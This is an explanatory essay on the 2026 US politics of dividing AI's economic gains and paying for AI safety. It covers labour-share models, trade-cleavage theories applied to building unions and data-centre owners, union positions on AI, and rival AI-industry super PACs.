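# Political coalitions over the distribution of AI gains and funding for safety

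## The parties, the gains and the money for safety

Artificial intelligence (AI) increases what people and firms can produce and changes who earns the resulting income. Government taxes, regulation and subsidies affect how this income is divided, so groups that stand to gain or lose form alliances to influence governments. These groups also argue about safety, because reducing the harm that AI systems can cause costs money and each group would prefer that another pay.

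In the United States, both arguments entered ordinary party politics in 2026. In an opinion essay that summer, *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI*, Gardels described a plan by Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont to put half the stock of the leading AI companies into a public fund. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, thought half was far too much and proposed a 2.5% levy, also payable in shares. President Trump said there was "something very interesting" about public shareholding. By Gardels's account, the politicians and the companies disagreed more about how large the public's share should be and who should hold it than about whether the public should have one.

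### What the gains are

AI gains are the extra income and output that AI produces. The same gain can reach people as wages, profits, rents or lower prices, depending on who has more bargaining power. Suppose an accounting firm charges $500 to prepare a tax return and pays $400 for the accountant's time. An AI tool that halves the time frees $200 on every return. An accountant whom the firm would struggle to replace can bargain for that $200 as higher wages. If she cannot, and the firm keeps its price, the $200 becomes profit for the firm's owners. If rival firms use the same tool and compete on price, clients get the $200 as lower prices. If only one company sells a tool that good, it can charge the firm nearly $200 a return and take most of the gain.

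Economists call that last kind of income rent, meaning income above the minimum that would keep a resource in its present use. If the owner of a data centre would keep it running for $2 per chip per hour, but can charge $5 because every other data centre is full, $3 of that is rent. Company accounts include rent in profit, so outsiders have trouble telling it from ordinary profit. An owner who loses part of a rent to tax still has reason to keep the resource working, but an investor who loses ordinary profit may put the money somewhere else.

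In practice, AI companies and their customers can share the gains. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts in 2026 before first selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) quoted the company as saying that one new model cut customers' costs per task by about 40% "while preserving our margins", so customers paid less and Anthropic kept its rate of profit on each sale. After paying to run its models for customers, Anthropic kept an estimated 85 cents of every dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 12 cents a year earlier. It still made an operating loss for the half-year because it spent the equivalent of 55% of its revenue on computing, mostly to train and research new models. Much of what its customers paid therefore went to the companies that supply the computers.

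The usual measure of the workers' side is the labour share, the percentage of a country's output that workers receive as pay. In the United States it was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to official figures in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). AI does not fully explain the decline, which has lasted decades. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) listed weaker unions and factory jobs moving abroad among the causes. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, reported that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the recent productivity gains predate AI.

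### The parties

Workers live mainly on wages, and unions bargain for many workers. Workers' interests in AI differ a good deal. An electrician who wires data centres has more work because of AI, while a model may do most of a junior office employee's job.

General owners of capital, such as supermarket chains and pension funds, hold shares, buildings, machines and businesses. They gain when AI cuts their costs, but they are also the AI companies' customers, so a high price for AI reduces their savings. According to Gardels, the top 10% hold 93% of all equities, but some workers are also small owners of capital, such as a nurse with a pension.

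Compute is the chips, data centres and power that companies use to train and run AI models. Its owners are chip makers such as Nvidia, cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out computers over the internet, and the firms that own data centres. Ownership is concentrated in a few large companies. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate in *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that Google alone holds roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute.

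Model developers train the models and sell access to them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. A developer that owns no data centres has to rent them from compute owners. To the extent that a developer has its own capacity, it is also a compute owner.

Governments tax, regulate and buy AI. They also decide how quickly a data centre gets its permits and grid connection, which gives them more bargaining power than debates over tax rates might suggest. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre, which is large but no longer big enough to train the leading models. In their model, a one-year delay in the United States cost the owner about $550 million, or 5.5% of the project's value over its life, while doubling the price of electricity cost $441 million. They concluded that a government able to shorten its approval times has considerable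 room to set conditions, including tax commitments. The model uses mostly public data and, as they acknowledge, many contestable assumptions, so the ranking of the costs is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

Voters choose the governments, and most of them are also workers or pensioners. They pay electricity bills, which is one reason towns across the United States have opposed new data centres. Voters rarely take part in negotiations between companies and officials, but they can remove the officials afterwards.

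One company can belong to several of these groups. Google is an owner of compute, because it designs its own AI chips and runs data centres, and a model developer, because it trains the Gemini models. It also owns part of Anthropic, a competitor. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation* (2026) valued that stake at more than $100 billion at Anthropic's share offering price. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google through 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). Google also resells Claude to its cloud customers for a fee.

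Anthropic described its cloud providers to investors as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". It warned in an earlier draft of the same document, covered in Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), that relying on so few partners could create conflicts of interest and reduce its access to compute. These ties make the companies' political positions hard to predict. A levy on model developers would cost Google money on Gemini and on its Anthropic shares, but would not apply to its compute rental business. A levy on compute would fall on Google's data centres. Google might recover some of it by charging Anthropic higher prices, but that would reduce the value of its Anthropic shares.

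### The scale of spending on compute

Five American companies planned to invest as much as $828 billion in 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. Amazon expected to spend $220 billion, Google's parent Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion, and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, up to $88 billion. The total covers all capital spending, including Amazon's warehouses and SpaceX's rockets. But the four largest spenders put most of the money into AI, and their combined spending is roughly three times what it was two years ago, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026).

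Phillips-Robins and colleagues expected companies and governments worldwide to put almost $1 trillion into data centres in 2026. JPMorgan forecast $900 billion for AI infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). For comparison, the United States is spending roughly $1 trillion on defence this fiscal year.

Model developers have signed long contracts to use these buildings. The Tech Portal put Anthropic's commitments at about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for compute, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion. Adding the commitments to the investment totals would count some spending twice, because a developer's payments over many years are partly how a cloud company recovers the cost of what it builds now. But the contracts give owners of compute an early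 claim on the developer's future income, which could leave less for workers, taxpayers or safety researchers who hope for a share later.

### What safety funding buys

Safety funding is money, staff or compute for research, testing and oversight that reduce harm from AI. The research includes alignment, which tries to make models do what people intend, and interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. In testing, for example, specialists try to get an unreleased model to help with a cyberattack and record how far they get. Government evaluators such as Britain's AI Security Institute do some of this work independently of the developers. They need access to the models, compute for their tests, and staff whom AI companies also want to hire.

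Much safety work happens inside the companies, where teams watch for misuse, guard models against theft and advise on whether a model is ready for release. Developers also give up sales when they restrict access to a model for safety, a cost that never appears in a budget. By mid-2026, for example, Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, to a small group of trusted companies and governments.

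Safety funding has to come out of the same income as dividends, wages and investment. Murugaboopathy (2026), in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*, reports that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle generated a record $542.9 billion in cash from their businesses in the first nine months of 2026 and spent more than that, $556.9 billion, on capital projects. Shareholders received 9.3% of the cash, down from 27.4% a year earlier.

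The companies cut share buybacks, which firms make when they have cash to spare, by 83%, but raised dividends, which investors treat as a commitment, from $33.9 billion to $37 billion. Murugaboopathy did not examine safety budgets, so it is unclear from these figures whether companies cut those too. The figures do suggest that when cash runs short, companies are less likely to cut an expense that outsiders expect and watch for than one that management can quietly drop.

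Safety work sometimes competes for chips as well as money. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic treats its compute as one pool for all purposes and says customers want more than it has. A chip running a safety experiment is therefore unavailable to serve paying customers or train the next model. The company does not disclose how it divides that compute. Governments face a similar choice, since a public evaluator's budget competes with schools, hospitals and tax cuts.

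### Five terms for describing a bargain

An ordinary block of flats is enough to explain the terms that economists and political scientists use for disputes like these.

A public good benefits everyone, including those who did not pay for it. If half the tenants in a building pay for a lamp outside the front door, it lights the path for the other half too, so each tenant is tempted to let the neighbours pay. Much safety work is a public good. A test that finds a dangerous flaw in a model protects people at home and abroad who never contributed to the test. Gardels argues that safety rules should be treated as a global public good on which the United States and China must both agree, since otherwise each will look for an advantage. Some safety work also recovers its cost, because a model that reliably follows instructions is easier to sell.

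A coalition is a set of groups that act together to win a policy or a particular division of income. The groups may have different aims but join because each could be ignored on its own. For example, a union and a small-business association could both back an AI tax, the union to fund retraining and the businesses to lower their own taxes.

An outside option is what a party gets if it doesn't reach an agreement. A tenant with an offer on another flat can press harder over the rent than one without. In wage negotiations, AI changes the outside options of both employers and workers. For example, an employer who can give a task to a model loses less if a worker refuses it. Outside options also differ between companies. Anthropic has told investors that moving its work to other cloud providers would be "costly, time-consuming", and this difficulty weakens its position in negotiations with its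 current providers.

A commitment problem arises when a bargain fails because one side will later have both the power and a reason to break it. Suppose a landlord promises to keep the rent low if the tenant pays for a new kitchen. Once the kitchen is in, the landlord can raise the rent, and the tenant cannot take the kitchen away. A tenant who expects this will not pay, even if the landlord is sincere, and both are left with the old kitchen. Similarly, an AI company that needs permits and public goodwill today may promise to share its gains when it is rich, but by then it may no longer need them.

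Safety promises are open to the same doubt. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would keep investing in safety research and take as long as necessary over new systems. He added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported. Investors can use the statement to judge what to expect from him, but it does not by itself stop him or a successor from changing course.

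A commitment device is an arrangement that makes a promise impossible to break or leaves anyone who breaks it worse off. For the tenant, it is a five-year, fixed-rent lease that a court will enforce. For AI, it might be a law, a contract with penalties, or shares that a company hands over before anyone knows what they will be worth.

Judging how AI gains will be divided and whether safety will be funded raises three questions. The first is who allies with whom, when a person can be both a worker and a shareholder and a company can collect rent from its rival. The second is what makes a promise binding on a party that later becomes strong enough to ignore it. The third is what makes a bargain last. Even a promise that binds a company today can lapse if a new coalition wins an election and rewrites the law behind it, or if the parties' outside options change so much that one of them would prefer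 no agreement.

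## How AI's effect on incomes shapes alliances among workers and owners

A group's preferences on AI policy depend largely on how AI affects its income. People whose pay rises with AI have reason to defend it, while those whose pay falls have reason to slow it down or ask for compensation. Economists have modelled who gains and loses. Political scientists who studied an earlier shock to incomes, the growth of international trade, worked out when people who gain or lose together also act together. The American fight over data centres in 2026 gives some evidence on whether those theories fit AI.

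### A smaller share of a larger output

Suppose an economy's output is worth 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40, and AI doubles that output to 200. If the labour share falls from 60% to 40%, workers receive 80 and owners 120, so workers gain 20 despite their smaller share. If it falls to 20%, workers receive 40 and owners 160, so workers lose 20. Workers break even at a labour share of 30%, because 30% of 200 is 60.

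If workers receive 40% of a total income of 200, both they and owners gain from AI and disagree only over the split. A union might then welcome the technology and bargain for 90 instead of 80. If workers receive 20% and expect no transfer from owners, they would be better off without AI, so it makes sense for them to oppose it. In principle, owners could transfer 30 to workers, which would leave workers with 70 and owners with 130, both more than before AI. Workers will accept this bargain only if they believe that owners will pay.

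The American labour share has fallen, but total pay has so far kept growing. AI could end that growth if it made people's work much less scarce than the machines they work with.

### When machines become the scarce input

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, set out conditions under which labour's share of income would fall well below 20%. They define transformative AI as AI that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than people. They argue that once it arrives, the share of income going to physical capital, including compute and robots, rises towards 100%, while the shares going to human cognitive work and AI software fall towards zero.

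The argument divides production into machines and instructions. Machines, such as lorries, cranes, robots and chips, act on the world by following instructions from people or AI software. More of either is of little use without the other. Growiec and colleagues write this as Y = F(K, G(H, AI)), where Y is output, K is physical capital, H is human cognitive work and AI is the software. G combines the instructions that people and software supply, and F combines those instructions with machines.

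When two inputs need each other in this way, the scarcer one earns more. In a simple case of the formula that Growiec and colleagues use as an illustration, output equals 2 ÷ (1/K + 1/S), where K is the number of machines and S is the total supply of instructions. With one unit of each, output is 1, and machines and instructions each earn half. If AI raises the supply of instructions to nine units and the number of machines stays the same, output rises only to 1.8. The owners of the machines then earn 90% of output, and the suppliers of instructions earn 0.18 in total, down from 0.5.

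People would lose out both because instructions as a whole would earn less and because software would supply a growing share of them. Companies that only make software would not keep the income for long either, because they can copy a model onto every available chip, and the shortage of chips would then limit output. Growiec and colleagues expect software's share of income to rise at first, perhaps sharply, before it declines. In the long run, a model developer that rents all its computers would do much worse than the owner of those computers.

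The result depends on several assumptions. AI must be able to replace people in every essential task. If some essential tasks still need a person, human work becomes the bottleneck and keeps a stable share of income, while the software's share rises temporarily and then falls to zero. The supply of AI must grow faster than the supply of human work, and each input must earn roughly what it contributes. People must keep control of the AI systems and of their own property.

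Another assumption is harder to reconcile with the conclusion. Growiec and colleagues expect people to save enough for machines and instructions to grow at the same rate in the long run. In their illustrative formula, the machines' share would then stop rising before it reached one. For the share to keep rising, compute would have to stay scarcer than the software that runs on it, but owners are adding compute very quickly. The paper describes where incomes would tend if transformative AI arrived, but does not forecast when that would happen.

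Even a partial shift from wages to capital would matter politically, because capital is distributed much less equally than the ability to work. Growiec and colleagues cite American Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in listed companies, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything. On these figures, a fall in labour's share of income would set most of the population against a small group of owners. But Growiec and colleagues add that manual workers might do well for a while if robots are slow to arrive, so workers would not all lose at once.

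### Workers whom AI needs and workers whom it replaces

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) leaves out capital. In the model, people build AI, so when AI suppliers compete, the labour share is always 100% and the conflict over income is entirely among workers.

Jackson and Kanik distinguish workers by their role. AI can do the work of replaceable workers, such as customer-service staff, translators and routine coders. Complementary workers, such as machine-learning engineers, are needed to build AI and can also work elsewhere in the economy. A third group, which includes doctors and teachers, neither builds AI nor competes with it. Jackson and Kanik drop this group from their tax analysis because its pay follows total output.

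An employer will not pay a replaceable worker more than the price of an AI that does the same job. As AI improves, that price falls, and the worker's wage falls with it. Pay rises across the economy for workers who complement AI, such as engineers, even if they never work on AI, because AI companies bid for them and other employers have to match the offers.

The size of the effect can be worked out from the simple settings in the paper's charts, where the three groups are the same size and start on the same wage, say 100, and only complementary workers build AI. If AI becomes three times as productive as it was when firms first found it worth using, total output rises by about 10%. Replaceable workers' wages fall to 55, complementary workers' wages rise to 165, and the third group's rise to 110. Average pay can therefore rise by 10% while a third of the workforce loses almost half its income,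 though these numbers only illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for any real economy.

Retraining helps the people who retrain, but in this model it does not narrow the pay gap between replaceable workers and those who build AI. During the transition, the ratio between the two wages depends only on how AI is made and how productive it is. If many translators became engineers, engineers' pay would fall, AI would become cheaper to build, and the remaining translators' pay would fall in the same proportion. If replaceable workers can also help to build AI, their losses end once they have all moved into that work, and their pay then rises with output again, though from a lower level.

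The two models imply different political divisions. If machines are the bottleneck, as Growiec and colleagues expect, the main conflict is between workers and owners. If skilled people are the bottleneck, as Jackson and Kanik assume, some workers have more in common with the AI companies than with other workers. Electricians who wire data centres are an example, though Jackson and Kanik do not discuss them. They meet the paper's definition of complementary workers because AI production needs their labour and so do hospitals and factories.

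Many workers do not know whether they will gain or lose from AI. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) compares models of which occupations AI threatens and finds that their forecasts differ widely. That may be why public opinion remains unsettled. Many people fear losing their own job to AI, yet a majority seem optimistic about its overall effects. This uncertainty makes people hard to recruit into an alliance on either side.

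### What competition passes on to consumers

Workers are also consumers, and competition could turn much of the companies' profit into lower prices. In the worse of the two cases above, workers' income falls from 60 to 40. If prices also fell by a third, the 40 would buy as much as 60 did before. Some of this is already happening with Anthropic's customers, who pay less per task than they did.

Competition reduces the rent a company earns from being the only seller of a good model. It has less effect on rent from a shortage of chips or grid connections, because even ten competing owners can charge a high price until someone builds more.

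Lower prices also do less for the workers whom AI replaces. Jackson and Kanik measure wages by what they can buy, so the fall in wages from 100 to 55 already accounts for cheaper goods. Competition among AI suppliers pushes replaceable workers' wages down further, because those wages follow the price of AI. A monopolist would keep that price higher, so firms would use less AI and replaceable workers' wages would fall less, although total output would be smaller. A translator whom AI can replace may therefore gain little from breaking up an AI monopoly, unless taxes on the winners compensate her.

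Gains and losses of the same total size can also have different political effects. A household may hardly notice a 2% fall in prices, while a call-centre worker who loses her job loses her whole wage, often at the same time as her colleagues. A union can organise those colleagues much more easily than anyone can organise the shoppers who gain from lower prices.

### Class and industry as lines of alliance

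Rogowski (1987), in *Political Cleavages and Changing Exposure to Trade*, explained alliances by class, meaning whether people live from labour, land or capital. He started from a theorem by the economists Wolfgang Stolper and Paul Samuelson that when a country trades more, owners of whatever is plentiful there compared with the rest of the world gain, while owners of whatever is scarce lose. Rogowski added the assumptions that winners try to continue the change while losers try to stop it, and that winners use their new wealth to gain political influence.

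Late nineteenth-century Britain, for example, had plenty of capital and labour but little land. Rogowski's theory predicts that industrialists and workers would unite for free trade against the landowners, and to a large extent they did. Germany had plenty of labour but little capital or land, and its industrialists and landowners joined forces against the workers to support trade protection.

Cheap AI resembles trade with a country that has an enormous supply of office workers, because it makes human cognitive work less scarce and the machines used with it more valuable. By Rogowski's reasoning about trade, we should expect workers to unite against owners of capital, who would use their gains to seek further advantage. Consistent with this view of owners' motives, *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* links the concentration of capital in AI to technology companies'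 stronger interest in regulatory capture, which means influencing regulators to serve the industry they oversee.

Hiscox (2001) argued in *Class Versus Industry Cleavages* that class alliances form only where workers and capital can move easily from one industry to another. Suppose imports hurt the steel industry. If steelworkers can take jobs in aircraft factories at similar pay, they will compete with the workers already there and lower wages in both places. All workers then share the loss and have a common interest in opposing imports. If steelworkers cannot move, the loss stays in the steel industry. They side with steel companies and demand a tariff, while aircraft workers side with aircraft companies, which want to export.

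Hiscox tested this on six Western countries over almost two centuries. He measured mobility mainly by how much wages and profits differed between industries, since people who can move easily leave badly paid industries until the differences shrink. In the United States, the differences were small between 1870 and 1914, when the parties voted almost unanimously on opposite sides of tariffs and fewer industry groups lobbied Congress. After 1945 the differences widened. Parties and union federations split internally and took vague positions on trade, while industry groups lobbied actively. Hiscox (2002), in *Commerce, Coalitions, and Factor Mobility*, found further support in congressional votes on trade bills.

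The pattern fits well, but Hiscox did not control for other possible causes, such as changes in electoral rules. He also acknowledged that politics can affect mobility, as when Swedish governments paid for retraining that made it easier for workers to move. Nobody seems to have repeated his measurements for the AI economy of 2026, so any comparison of current alliances with the theories lacks a separate measure of mobility.

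### Building unions and the owners of data centres

The American Infrastructure Alliance (2026) announced its launch in September, describing itself as the first nationwide partnership between labour and business to promote responsible data-centre growth. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) lists backers including OpenAI, the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, the investment firm Blackstone and QTS, a data-centre operator that Blackstone owns. The unions represent electricians, plumbers, ironworkers, insulators and sheet-metal workers. The alliance plans to campaign in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Indiana and South Carolina. It wants to work with officials on data-centre standards and hopes they will then drop proposals for moratoriums (temporary bans) on new construction. It is separate from the groups that spent on the 2026 election campaigns.

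The companies bring work and training money to the partnership. Earlier in 2026, North America's Building Trades Unions, a federation of 14 trades, signed agreements with Meta, OpenAI and the investment firm BlackRock to fund apprenticeships and hire more union members, according to Labor Notes' *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (2026). The unions bring members who can defend data centres in towns where the companies are unpopular. In a poll the alliance commissioned in Ohio, 67% of people viewed data centres unfavourably and 18% favourably, but opinion reversed when the pollsters added promises of low electricity prices, jobs and tax revenue. Since the alliance supports data centres, the reversal is weaker evidence than the unpopularity.

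Unions had helped the industry before the alliance existed. AP's *In the PR battle for AI data centers* (2026) reported that they had worked against a moratorium in Maine, a proposal that Illinois data centres supply their own energy, and an end to Virginia's sales-tax exemption. A Colorado senator who sponsored a data-centre bill said it was "never going to get through without labor support", according to E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*. She had added an incentive to win the unions over, but they still opposed the bill.

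Hiscox's theory explains this alliance well. The alliance's members are workers and owners in one industry, and the companies Nichols named include no retailers or manufacturers. A supermarket chain also owns capital, but it gains from cheap AI wherever the data centres are, so it has little reason to pay for a campaign in Iowa.

Data centres account for only 2.3% of national construction spending, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026), but some union branches depend on them. Officials told AP that data centres provided at least 40% of work hours for the building trades around Columbus, Ohio, and at least half for Local 26, the Washington, D.C., branch of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW).

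In *Union electricians welcome data center boom*, Hsu (2026) interviewed Jimmy Herrera, a Local 26 apprentice who earns $43 an hour and had just gone up to 60 hours a week. If all his overtime paid time and a half, he would earn about $3,010 a week, compared with $1,720 for 40 hours. Herrera could wire a hospital instead, so he is not tied to data centres as a specialised steelworker might be to steel. But he would probably lose the overtime, which gives him a stake in the boom. The union's factory members also have a stake, because they make transformers, switchgear and batteries for data centres (IBEW, *‘Essential to the Future of AI’*, 2026).

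Building unions also have limited alternatives to working on data centres. Mark McManus, president of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, told AP that if his union refused the work, "the data centers would still be getting built". He estimated that his members work on more than 90% of data-centre projects. A survey by a contractors' association suggested that union members do only about a third of the work on data centres, as they do on commercial buildings generally. Both figures can be right, because a project with a few union plumbers counts towards McManus's total. The figures suggest that developers could find non-union workers for many jobs.

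By December, public opposition had improved the unions' bargaining position. Labor Notes counted five states that had suspended approvals of new data centres and 14 more that were considering it. A developer that needs a permit in a hostile county needs local supporters, so unions can ask for more in return for their support. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) argued that construction unions could use this position to make demands on safety, job protection and the distribution of profits.

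Some building unions have already attached conditions to their support for data centres. LIUNA (2026), the labourers' union, praised Pennsylvania's stricter rules as a national model. NABTU, the building trades' federation, backed a Senate bill that would set labour standards for data-centre construction. Both positions protect union jobs without stopping construction.

The union members Labor Notes interviewed in nine local branches were less enthusiastic about data centres than their leaders. They complained of long weeks on crowded sites and of apprentices with few experienced electricians to learn from. Many expected data centres to raise their electricity bills. Two would speak only under false names because union officers did not want members to criticise the projects in public. Labor Notes is a magazine for union activists, and its interviews are not a random sample. Still, officers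 also care about membership and dues, so they may support data centres more strongly than members do.

### Unions in occupations that AI threatens

Unions outside construction have taken a range of positions. Bloomberg Law covered the dispute inside the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, and *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) covered the Teamsters, whose members include drivers. The table combines both accounts.

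| Organisation | New data centres | AI in the workplace |
|---|---|---|
| IBEW | Opposes any ban | Asks mainly for labour standards on data-centre projects |
| National Nurses United | Endorsed a national moratorium | Objects to AI that sets staffing levels or monitors nurses |
| Association of Flight Attendants | President favours a slowdown, but by June the union had not endorsed a moratorium | Wants rules against AI monitoring and job losses |
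| American Federation of Teachers | Does not support a moratorium | Wants "protections and safeguards" |
| Teamsters | No single national position reported | Want a human safety operator in driverless vehicles |
| AFL-CIO | Wants union labour, and companies that pay their share of energy and water costs | Wants limits on surveillance and disclosure when employers use AI in hiring |

Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced the proposal for a national moratorium, which would last until AI safeguards were in place. At its convention in June 2026, the AFL-CIO adopted a resolution that avoided the question of whether to build fewer data centres, which divided its members. The president of the flight attendants' union said the resolution fell short. Hiscox expected federations to take this kind of position when workers in different industries have different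 interests.

The unions agree much more about AI at work. *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* (Hsu, 2026) reports an AFL-CIO survey of 1,200 workers, in which 95% wanted people rather than AI to decide on hiring, firing and pay, and 94% wanted to know if their employer was using AI to monitor them. An electrician and a nurse can share these concerns because their employers could use the same software. On this issue, the divide is between workers and owners, more or less as Rogowski's theory predicts.

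Income does not explain every union's position. Jackson and Kanik count nurses among the workers whose pay rises with output, and hospitals still need them at the bedside. Yet the nurses' union has gone further in opposing data centres than any other union in the table. Its objections concern staffing levels, nurses' judgement and patient safety, and some hospitals have negotiated with it over these issues.

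Some activists want a single class alliance. In Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), Stephen Lerner urged the whole labour movement to oppose data centres and the power of technology companies. His appeal suggests that the movement had not yet united.

### The Nevada Teamsters

The Nevada Teamsters represent 30,000 workers in construction, transport and hospitality, so the union includes both workers who may gain from AI and workers who may lose from it. Data centres near Reno generated 850,000 hours of work a month in 2026, about as much as in the whole of 2022, according to electricians' union figures reported by CNA. In Las Vegas, the casino company MGM laid off about 200 call-centre workers in 2025, and driverless taxis compete with drivers and valets. One consultancy estimated that AI and automation could put up to 92,000 hospitality jobs in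 southern Nevada at risk by 2035, about a third of the total.

The Teamsters began looking for a common position in April, ahead of the November elections, and interviewed more than 180 candidates. The union was unlikely to support those who wanted to ban new data centres or did not back strong protections for workers. The union's choice for governor, Aaron Ford, proposed to stop new tax breaks for data centres, protect residents from higher energy costs and regulate AI's effect on jobs. Under this compromise, construction members keep their work, while drivers and hotel staff get a promise of protection that depends on what a future governor does.

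CNA also met Christopher Williams, who earned $18.50 an hour as a cook in California before moving to Reno, where he earns more than $22 at a data-centre site. He had doubts about building data centres everywhere, but said that someone else would take the job if he did not. If many workers can move between such jobs, wages in kitchens and on building sites should affect each other, and Hiscox's theory would predict broader alliances. One case cannot show how common such moves are.

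The dispute over driverless vehicles shows a limit of the comparison with trade. When imports hurt an industry, its workers and owners usually lose together. When a taxi company replaces its drivers, the owners gain at the drivers' expense. Even if drivers find it hard to change industry, they have no reason to side with the company. The Teamsters are therefore fighting Waymo, Tesla and other driverless-vehicle companies, while electricians campaign alongside OpenAI. Hiscox's theory applies to AI only in industries that need more of their workers' labour as AI expands. In 2026, data-centre construction meets that condition, but driverless transport does not.

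### If construction slows or AI reaches manual trades

Demand for construction workers depends on how much data-centre capacity companies add each year, not on how much already exists. CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* estimates that each new megawatt requires about five person-years of skilled labour. Adding 10,000 megawatts in a year would employ about 50,000 people. If companies added 5,000 megawatts the next year, they would need half as many, even though total capacity was still growing.

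Few of those workers could stay on in the finished buildings. TechRadar's *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group* cites a figure from Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that wants a moratorium, that only about 23,000 people worked permanently in American data centres in 2024. Don Slaiman, the political coordinator of Local 26, disputes that the work is temporary. He told Hsu that his union has contracts that run for years and that its members will keep upgrading the equipment.

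By Hiscox's reasoning, the effect on the alliance would depend on what caused a slowdown in data centre construction. If states banned construction, electricians and developers would both lose and would probably work together more closely. If companies stopped building because they had too much capacity or too little money, developers would have no work to offer, and electricians who could find other jobs would have little reason to keep defending data centres at council meetings. Union branches that had come to depend on the work might join the owners in asking for subsidies.

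By Rogowski's reasoning, the unemployed builders would look for work elsewhere, and their competition would lower wages there too. More workers would then share the same loss, and building unions would move closer to the nurses and drivers. American history gives some reason to doubt this would happen quickly. In 1930, as the Depression began, each industry lobbied Congress for its own tariffs, and in many industries workers and owners lobbied together.

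Robots that could do manual work would strain the alliance further. Growiec and colleagues suggest that it may take longer to replace human hands than brains, so manual workers' gains could last for years but still be temporary. Once robots could wire a data centre, its owner would save money by employing fewer electricians. Both theories would then predict that electricians turn against the owners. Rogowski's would also suggest that they would join office workers and drivers in a broad class alliance, with a common interest in a share of the income from capital.

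The change would probably come task by task. A robot that could pull cable but not test a switchboard would replace some electricians and make others more valuable. Members of the electricians' union would then have the same disagreement that the Nevada Teamsters tried to settle in 2026.

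## How AI companies and voters divided in the 2026 United States elections

Building unions and data-centre owners campaigned together in 2026, but the owners of AI companies were divided. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic funded rival political networks, which fought over who should write the rules for AI. Over the same months, voters turned against data centres, and in November the Democrats won control of Congress.

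### Two networks of donors

Both networks work through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future started in August 2025, and its larger donors come from venture capital and OpenAI. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the biggest donors. The network has a Republican arm, American Mission, and a Democratic one, Think Big.

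Public First appeared some months later to counter it. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while governments made AI policy, according to WYSU (2026). CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reported that the nonprofit may use the gift only to educate the public about AI policy. The gift can still help a campaign indirectly by freeing other donors' money for election advertising. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million of his own. Public First Action does not publish a donor list, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its money comes from people connected with Anthropic.

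The AI companies were also divided internally. Brad Carson, who heads Public First Action, told CNBC that employees of OpenAI and Google had given to it. After OpenAI staff objected to Leading the Future's campaigning, Brockman cancelled a second gift of $25 million, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. Ron Conway, an investor and the only Democratic donor the network had named, distanced himself from it in October. Other employees of AI companies formed a third group, the Guardrails Alliance, which collects small donations and wants stronger oversight of the industry, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026). AI companies find these employees hard to replace, which may explain why Brockman responded to his colleagues but not to outside critics.

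### What each network gains from its preferred rules

The networks disagree most about preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. Leading the Future wants one national rulebook with light requirements. A developer normally sells the same model in all fifty states, so one strict state can in effect set the standard for the whole country. A federal override would end that and spare small companies the cost of following several sets of rules, which matters to an investment firm with stakes in many of them.

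Public First wants states to remain free to act until Congress passes strong rules. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so federal rules of any kind are hard to pass. If Congress does nothing, state laws stay in force. Failure to reach a deal would therefore suit Public First better than its opponents, so it can wait for an offer that includes real federal safeguards.

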